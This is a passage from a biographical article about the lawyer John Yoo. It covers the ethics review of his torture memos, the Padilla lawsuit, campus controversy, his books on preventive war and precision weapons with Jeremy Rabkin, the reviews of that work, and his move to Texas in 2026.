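- **Intent.** He told the investigators that he had looked at the Supreme Court's cases "quickly" and found them confused. The opinions conveyed none of that uncertainty.
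- **Defenses.** The junior lawyer told him that the government had withdrawn a proposed condition to the Convention against Torture, one that would have preserved defenses such as self-defense, to make clear that torture could not be justified. He left the section as it was.
- **Sources.** The August 2002 opinion credited "leading scholarly commentators" with the argument that interrogators could claim self-defense, but cited only one article. When Bybee asked about the plural while Yoo was drafting the Pentagon opinion, Yoo added an article by Alan Dershowitz that did not support the point.

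The investigators also faulted the secret opinion for ignoring the legal history of water torture. American military tribunals had convicted Japanese soldiers of it after the Second World War, and in 1983 the Justice Department had charged a Texas sheriff and three deputies who used it on prisoners. Bybee replied that he would have included this history if he had known about it.

#### The missing steel seizure case

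The most conspicuous omission was *Youngstown*, the leading case on the division of power between Congress and the president. In it, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War. Mora had also thought Yoo was wrong to ignore the case. The Office of Professional Responsibility accepted that lawyers could disagree about whether it applied to interrogation, but held that a candid opinion had to discuss it.

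Bybee answered that his readers were expert government lawyers who "did not need a primer on the separation of powers." In *War by Other Means*, Yoo argued that *Youngstown* was about labor disputes, which the Constitution leaves to Congress, and that earlier OLC opinions had not applied it to national security. That argument is respectable, and he could have put it in the opinion, but it is hard to reconcile with his own use of the case in September 2001.

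#### The village

In an interview in July 2005, the investigators asked Yoo how far the commander-in-chief power went, and whether a president could order the massacre of a village of people who were resisting. Yoo said "Yeah," because that would be a tactical decision. He also answered "Sure" when they then asked about exterminating a village of civilians.

In *Response to the U.S. Department of Justice Office of Professional Responsibility*, Yoo's lawyer, Miguel Estrada, objected that the investigators had left out the context. Yoo had gone on to mention Truman's use of atomic bombs on two Japanese cities, which he called "a terrible thing." He had also said that horrible examples could not settle which branch holds a power, because one could just as easily imagine Congress giving the order.

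In context, Yoo was describing the limits of a power, not recommending its use. But he did not take back the answer, which follows from his theory. If Congress cannot regulate tactical decisions in war, it cannot forbid this one. He was more guarded in public. At a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing on June 26, 2008, Representative John Conyers asked him whether a president could order a suspect buried alive. Yoo did not say whether a president had that power. He said that he did not think he had ever given such advice, and that no American president would find it necessary.

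Yoo argued more broadly at the hearing that the statute's terms were vague, that courts had given almost no guidance, and that his office gave legal advice while others made policy. Estrada added that the investigators had never shown the advice on any technique to be wrong. A full federal appeals court had since read the statute's intent requirement much as Yoo had. That ruling suggests his reading of intent was defensible, but it does not rebut the charge that he hid how unsettled the law was.

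### Why Margolis overruled it

The finding needed the approval of David Margolis, a career official who had reviewed nearly all of OPR's reports for almost seventeen years. On January 5, 2010, Margolis refused to adopt the finding or to let OPR refer Yoo to the bar. *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct* (Margolis, 2010) was published the next month.

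OPR's rules define misconduct as intentionally or recklessly violating a "known, unambiguous obligation." Margolis did not believe the investigators had identified one. Their first two drafts had not applied that test. For the final version, they drew partly on two statements of good practice for OLC lawyers, written in 2004 and 2005, after Yoo had left. They also cited the ethics rule that requires independent judgment and candid advice. Nearly all the cases Margolis found under that rule involved lawyers with a conflict of interest, such as a financial stake or a sexual relationship with a client.

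Goldsmith, who had withdrawn the opinions but opposed punishing the lawyers who wrote them, also influenced him. Goldsmith pointed out that Robert Jackson, as attorney general in 1940, had written a weak opinion to justify trading destroyers to Britain for bases. He argued that any standard Jackson would have failed must be wrong. Jackson later wrote the *Youngstown* opinion that Yoo was criticized for omitting.

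Margolis accepted that a lawyer must not knowingly or recklessly give wrong advice, and he called Yoo's intent "a close question." A former aide to Ashcroft had told the investigators that Yoo would have refused to write opinions that conflicted with his view of presidential power. Margolis concluded that Yoo had not set out to mislead anyone, but feared that loyalty to his "own ideology and convictions" had clouded his judgment about his duty to his client.

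"Poor judgment" was also a formal finding, one step below misconduct. It applies when a lawyer acts in "marked contrast" to what the department may reasonably expect, even if he breaks no clear rule. Margolis found that Yoo and Bybee had overstated the certainty of their conclusions and said too little about counterarguments. He considered the passages on severe pain, presidential power and self-defense flawed, and called the memos "an unfortunate chapter" in OLC's history.

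His reasoning about the standard is persuasive, since it would be unfair to discipline a lawyer under guidelines written after the fact. He is less convincing when he excuses the omissions by saying that the readers were a few senior lawyers who knew Yoo's views. The CIA cabled Yoo's advice on intent word for word to its interrogators, who had no reason to know that other lawyers disputed it.

### Padilla v. Yoo

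José Padilla, an American citizen, was arrested at a Chicago airport in May 2002 on suspicion of planning a radioactive bomb attack. The next month President Bush declared him an enemy combatant, and the military held him in a Navy brig in South Carolina for more than three and a half years. A civilian jury later convicted him on other terrorism charges. In January 2008 he and his mother sued Yoo, asking for one dollar in damages and a declaration that his treatment had been unconstitutional.

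Padilla alleged that interrogators had isolated him, disrupted his sleep, shackled him in painful positions, threatened to kill him and given him mind-altering drugs. He also said they had kept him from his lawyers, his family and the practice of his religion. He connected Yoo to this treatment by citing the opinions and *War by Other Means*, in which Yoo wrote that he had reviewed the material on Padilla and advised that Padilla qualified as an enemy combatant.

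Yoo asked the court to dismiss the case under qualified immunity, the rule that officials cannot be sued for damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. In June 2009 Judge Jeffrey White, a Bush appointee, let most of it proceed. He had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true. He held that government lawyers, like other officials, are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of what they do.

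The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, unanimously reversed the lower court in May 2012. The Supreme Court had ruled the year before that a right is clearly established only if existing precedent puts the question "beyond debate." The appeals judges found that when Yoo worked at OLC, no court had settled whether a citizen held as an enemy combatant had the same constitutional protections as an ordinary prisoner. They also found that although torturing a citizen was clearly unconstitutional, it was not yet clear that the treatment Padilla described amounted to torture.

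The judges did not hold that the treatment was lawful or that Yoo's advice was correct, and no trial tested Padilla's account. In *Yoo has nothing to fear. Should we?*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California, Hector Villagra (2013) argued that victims now seemed unable to hold officials like Yoo accountable even through civil suits. His worry is partly justified, because the judges relied on the debate inside the government over what counted as torture, and Yoo's own opinions had been part of that debate.

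### Berkeley and the calls for prosecution

Berkeley law students petitioned in 2004 for Yoo to repudiate the August 2002 opinion or resign. The demands grew in April 2008, when the government released the Pentagon opinion. That month the National Lawyers Guild, a left-wing bar association, called on the university to dismiss him.

Christopher Edley, the law school's dean, replied that month. He believed Yoo had "offered bad ideas and even worse advice" in government, but said this could not justify dismissing a tenured professor or even opening an inquiry that might frighten others. He cited the university's rule on criminal conduct, which requires a court conviction for an act that clearly shows unfitness to teach. He added that a legal adviser was not morally equivalent to the officials who gave the orders or the interrogators who carried them out.

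Yoo's critics objected that academic freedom protects scholarship, not what a professor does as a government lawyer. Edley answered that a university should not decide for itself that someone has committed a crime. That left the matter to prosecutors, who never charged Yoo.

In 2007, German prosecutors declined to act on a complaint that named Yoo and other officials. In 2011, a Spanish judge shelved a case against six Bush administration lawyers and passed it to the US Justice Department. A private tribunal in Kuala Lumpur tried Yoo in his absence and convicted him of war crimes in 2012, but it had no power to enforce its verdict.

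In December 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary of its investigation into the CIA program. Erwin Chemerinsky, then dean of the law school at the University of California, Irvine, called for Yoo's prosecution, arguing that drafting the memos amounted to a conspiracy to violate a federal statute. Such a case would have been hard to win, because a prosecutor would have had to prove criminal intent beyond a reasonable doubt, and Margolis had not found it even more likely than not that Yoo knowingly gave false advice. In mid-2017 Chemerinsky became dean of the law school at Berkeley, where Yoo was still on the faculty.

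## Berkeley, the think tanks and the book with Jeremy Rabkin, 2003 to 2026

In 2003, Yoo returned to Berkeley and became a visiting scholar at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington, according to the Hudson Institute. He is now a nonresident senior fellow at AEI. At Berkeley, he has held the Emanuel S. Heller chair in law since at least 2017. He was later also a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University. Hoover's profile of him lists the fellowship in the past tense, without dates, and his recent biographies omit it.

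### From presidential power to preventive war

*Crisis and Command* (2010) is Yoo's history of the presidency from George Washington to George W. Bush. He argued that the presidents Americans most admire, such as Washington, Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt, were those who used their powers most boldly in emergencies. The weakness of the argument is that people admire these presidents in hindsight, and the fact that one president was right to act boldly is little guide to how much power to trust to the next. The Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' association, invited Yoo to speak on the subject at the University of Texas in February 2010, according to UT News' *University of Texas School of Law Federalist Society Hosts Talk* (2010).

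Yoo had mostly asked who in the American government may start a war, but in *Point of Attack* (2014) he asked when international law should let any country start one. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except with the Security Council's approval or in self-defense against an armed attack. Many lawyers also accept a strike to stop an imminent attack. The traditional standard for such a strike comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in 1837, and requires that the need for self-defense be "instant" and "overwhelming." Preventive war, which targets a threat that is not yet imminent, fails that test.

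Yoo thought the test suited armies massing on a border. Terrorists may give no visible warning, and a hostile government can spend years building a nuclear weapon without being about to use it. He proposed asking instead whether striking first would do the world more good than harm. His earlier article *Using Force* (2004) had set out the basic calculation, which multiplies the probability of an attack by the damage it would do. By that measure, a 1 percent chance of an attack that kills a million people counts the same as a certain attack that kills 10,000.

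He also argued that a country that destroys a rogue state's nuclear program protects everyone else too, but it alone spends the money and loses the lives. He applied the same reasoning to a country that stops a massacre abroad. Yoo concluded that these incentives will lead governments to use force too rarely, and that a strict legal ban makes the problem worse.

The point about incentives is a good one, but the test is only as reliable as its estimates, and the government that wants to attack makes those estimates. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq to remove weapons stockpiles that did not exist. A general right of preventive war would also give both sides of a rivalry a reason to strike first, since each would know that the other could lawfully strike early.

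Yoo's test also depends on the harm and expense of a war. If a government can destroy a laboratory without invading the country, many more preventive attacks will pass the test.

### Why states fight, and what precise weapons might change

Yoo took up that possibility in *Embracing the Machines: Rationalist War and New Weapons Technologies*, which the California Law Review published in 2017. The article uses the bargaining theory of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Fearon asked why governments fight at all, since war harms both sides and two governments that could foresee the result should do better by agreeing to it without fighting.

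Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 to each of them. Both believe the stronger country has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. Fighting is worth 50 to the stronger country (60 minus 10) and 30 to the weaker (40 minus 10). Any deal that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than a war would.

They may still fight because of private information. If the stronger country has secret weapons that raise its chances to 85 percent, it will insist on at least 75 percent, while its rival will concede no more than 70. The stronger country could reveal that it has the weapons, but a bluffing government would make the same claim, so the rival has reason to doubt it. They may also fight because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. A country that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to demand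 more later, so its rival may prefer to fight now while it still has a chance. Fearon's theory thus explains preventive war as a failure of commitment.

Yoo had used the theory before. In *Rational War and Constitutional Design* (2006), he and the law professor Jide Nzelibe argued that a president can make a threat more credible by asking Congress to support it, and should be free to decide when to send that signal. In the 2017 article, a government sends the signal with weapons. It might, for example, shut down a port's computers for a day or destroy an unmanned radar station. The other side would learn what its opponent can do and how serious it is, and could settle before the dispute became a war. Better surveillance and quick, limited punishment might also make it harder to cheat on a settlement.

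The theory also gives reasons for doubt. In the example, the range of acceptable deals is 20 wide because the war would cost the two sides a combined 20. If new weapons cut the cost to 2 for each side, the range shrinks to 4, and a much smaller misjudgment will start a war. A signal that is easy to send is also easy for a bluffer to send. And cyber weapons are hard to demonstrate, since an attack can reveal to the victim which flaw to repair.

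In an April 2024 essay for *Drones* (Cropsey, Moyar and Yoo, 2024), a Hoover Institution collection, Yoo answered the objection that cheaper force will tempt governments to use it. He wrote that the danger of the era is that defenders of international order are "too hesitant," not that they act too quickly. He had made the same argument in *Point of Attack*, and readers who rejected it then have little reason to accept it in the essay.

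### Jeremy Rabkin and "Striking Power"

Jeremy Rabkin, Yoo's co-author on the book about these weapons, taught government at Cornell for over two decades and joined George Mason University's law school in June 2007. He is now an emeritus professor there, according to the Federalist Society. His *Law Without Nations?* (2005) defended national sovereignty against the claims of international law. He had also proposed the law of war at sea as a model for cyber conflict in *Navigating Conflicts in Cyberspace* (2013), written with the computer scientist Ariel Rabkin. Navies long seized enemy merchant ships, and governments licensed private raiders to help, so the analogy favors letting states attack an enemy's commerce online.

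It is unclear how the collaboration began. Rabkin was on AEI's board of academic advisers when the book came out, and Yoo was a scholar there, but this does not show that they planned it at AEI. The book's web address at the Australian bookseller NewSouth Books appears to preserve a working title close to that of Yoo's article. The book may have grown out of the article, though a web address is weak evidence.

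In *Striking Power*, Rabkin and Yoo (2017) argue that the United States should embrace robotic, cyber and space weapons because they make force more precise. A state could use them to coerce an opponent without conquering it, which would require fewer soldiers and cause fewer deaths on both sides. To get that benefit, governments would have to give up the rule that protects civilian infrastructure from deliberate attack. Rabkin and Yoo doubt that treaties can restrain the new weapons, and fear that trying would leave threats such as terrorism and nuclear proliferation unanswered.

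Rabkin and Yoo's most radical proposal is to allow more attacks on civilian infrastructure. The law of armed conflict lets armies attack a power station if it serves a military purpose, but not to make civilians' lives harder. Rabkin and Yoo would "prefer an attack on civilian infrastructure" to one on a military base if it took less force and put fewer lives at risk. They would still forbid direct attacks on civilians. Their main legal objection is to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that expanded the protection of civilian property. The United States has never ratified it. Many lawyers think its central rules now bind every country through custom, but Rabkin and Yoo dispute this.

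Rabkin and Yoo again cite Kosovo as a precedent. NATO bombed Serbian power stations, bridges and broadcasting towers in 1999, and they write that its lawyers "turned somersaults" to call these military targets. They want governments to admit when they are putting pressure on civilians, and add that trade embargoes already do this, sometimes with the Security Council's authority. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, since an embargo can hurt a population for years. But it may be a reason to restrict embargoes more tightly rather than permit attacks on the power supply. In his 2024 essay, Yoo suggested paralyzing Iran's banking system or stock market as an alternative to attacks that could kill thousands.

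Yoo and Rabkin would drop the requirement that a threat be imminent before a country may start a war. Their example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program without directly injuring anyone. They also use Stuxnet to dismiss fears of a "cyber Pearl Harbor," because it reportedly took four or five years and billions of dollars to develop. These two uses are in tension, because if a good cyber weapon takes that long to build, a president can hardly count on having the right one ready in a crisis.

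Rabkin and Yoo see autonomous weapons as one more technical advance. They argue that commanders remain responsible for these weapons, as they are for their troops, because a person decides to deploy the weapon even though an algorithm may choose the target. This argument works less well when a commander can't predict the weapon's behavior. If the weapon attacks a school bus for reasons nobody foresaw, it is harder to hold the commander responsible, since commanders ordinarily answer for crimes they ordered, or knew or should have known about.

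### Two reviewers

Vincent Vitkowsky, a New York lawyer who led the Federalist Society's practice group on international and national security law, called the book "groundbreaking and timely" in the society's *Cyber, Robotic, and Space Weapons in International Conflict*. He agreed that the rules for cyber war were unsettled and that academics had declared more rules to be law than governments had accepted. The Tallinn Manual, the best-known attempt to set out those rules, was written by experts who met under NATO's sponsorship and is not binding on governments.

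Vitkowsky's objections carry more weight because he was a sympathetic reader. Rabkin and Yoo had described the effect of cutting off a city's electricity as "inconvenience." He replied that people would die, because traffic lights would go dark, ambulances would arrive late and hospital equipment would fail. While he was writing, Texas hospitals were evacuating infants from intensive care before Hurricane Harvey for fear that their respirators would lose power. He also pointed out that computer viruses spread. Stuxnet reached machines its makers had not targeted.

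In a second review, *Will Emerging Weapons Change the Law of War?* (Vitkowsky, 2017), he added that a weapon can hit exactly what its operators intend and still have political effects that nobody intended. The victim of a limited attack meant as a warning may take it for the start of a war. This is a central problem for the signaling argument, because a signal works only if the other side understands it correctly.

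Antonio Perez, a law professor at the Catholic University of America, was more critical. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bots* (2019), he objected that Rabkin and Yoo treated "theoretical possibilities as morally certain outcomes." He preferred the approach of Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre wants people to stay involved as moral judges and as a safeguard when machines fail. One of his examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disregarded a computer's false warning of an American nuclear attack.

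Perez also likened Rabkin and Yoo to German lawyers in the First World War, who argued that the old rules for capturing merchant ships did not fit submarines, which had no room for a captured crew and were vulnerable on the surface. British lawyers answered that the duty to save passengers and crew applied to every vessel, whatever its technology. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Rabkin and Yoo want to use new weapons to spare lives, but it does identify the real disagreement, which is whether a new weapon creates a gap in the law or falls under existing principles.

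His largest worry was about democracy, because governments that need mass armies must win the support of the people who serve in them, and robots reduce that need. This also matters for Yoo's constitutional theory, because a short campaign with weapons the Pentagon already owns may end before Congress can vote on its funding.

The book also found an audience among people who work on weapons. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear warheads, announced a February 2018 event on the book at the laboratory (*Striking Power*, 2018).

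### Ukraine and the new rules on autonomous weapons

Rabkin and Yoo had written that war "might now come at lower cost, for a shorter time, and with less violence." The war in Ukraine has so far given little support to that claim. Both armies set out to build a million drones in 2024, according to the military historian Bing West in *Drones*, and the weapons had already caused tens of thousands of casualties. Mark Moyar, another historian in the collection, thought that drones had strengthened defense against attack and helped to produce a long war of attrition. The war shows that precise weapons on both sides do not guarantee a short conflict, though it is not a complete test of the claim, since Rabkin and Yoo mainly had in mind limited strikes by Western powers.

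Yoo's essay in the collection was more cautious than the book. He noted the trenches and massed artillery, and called the benefits of the new technology "evolutionary—not revolutionary." But he still wanted to reconsider the legal immunity of civilian infrastructure, and still thought early regulation would fail.

He expects failure because governments will not accept limits on a weapon until they know how it affects the balance of power, and because they cannot easily check what is in another country's software. He observed that nuclear weapons are easier to count, yet the United States and the Soviet Union took almost three decades to agree on their first limits. *Striking Power* gives older examples, such as the crossbow. A church council called for a ban on it in 1139, but armies kept using it because it worked.

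The record of weapons bans is more mixed than this suggests. Rabkin and Yoo accept that bans on chemical weapons have been fairly successful, and they propose a narrow ban on space weapons designed to hit targets on the ground. In 1995 governments also banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before armies had widely used them. But blinding lasers were easy to give up because few generals thought they needed them. Autonomous weapons are harder to give up, as the crossbow was, because more generals see a need for them.

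On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that experts have two years to produce a text and that the conference did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

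So far this fits Yoo's prediction fairly well, because two leading military powers are unwilling to commit. But he expected governments to wait until they understood the weapons, and they may have learned enough from several years of heavy drone use in Ukraine to stop waiting. A binding text that the major powers joined would count strongly against him, but a voluntary one would be consistent with most of his argument.

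### Trump, the conspiracy investigation and Texas

In February 2017 Yoo wrote in The New York Times that even he, with his broad view of presidential power, was seriously concerned about how Donald Trump was using it. By 2020 he had changed his mind. In *Defender in Chief*, published that year, he argued that Trump had protected the presidency, as the framers designed it, from opponents in Congress, the courts and the bureaucracy. His argument did not depend on admiring Trump's character, since later presidents would inherit the same powers.

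He also advised the administration. In June 2020 the Supreme Court blocked Trump's attempt to end DACA, an Obama program that shields from deportation many immigrants who came to the country as children. Yoo told the Associated Press that year that he had explained to officials several times how the ruling opened the way to enormous new presidential power. He argued that if a president can create such a program alone and his successor cannot easily end it, Trump could create programs of his own.

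On June 29, 2026, Yoo confirmed that he would advise a Justice Department investigation into whether former law enforcement and intelligence officials had conspired against Trump. ABC News' *Professor known for 'torture memos' will advise conspiracy probe* (2026), an Associated Press report, names Joe diGenova, a former federal prosecutor, as the head of the inquiry. At least part of the inquiry concerns the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. Earlier reviews of that investigation had found multiple errors but identified no crime by a senior official. A former FBI lawyer had pleaded guilty to doctoring an email. DiGenova said only that Yoo was a lawyer and would be helping.

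In November 2026 Yoo announced that he would leave Berkeley the next year for the School of Civic Leadership at the University of Texas at Austin. He had been a visiting professor at the school and was a senior research fellow at the university's Civitas Institute. The College Fix's *Conservative professor leaves UC Berkeley Law* (2026) quotes him as saying that his departure would reduce the number of conservative professors of public law at Berkeley "by 100 percent." The Korea Daily's *Conservative Legal Scholar Leaves UC Berkeley After 33 Years* (2026) reported that he was leaving because he thought Berkeley had become complacent, with a uniformly progressive culture and less freedom of thought. He denied that the old controversies or pressure on campus had driven him out.
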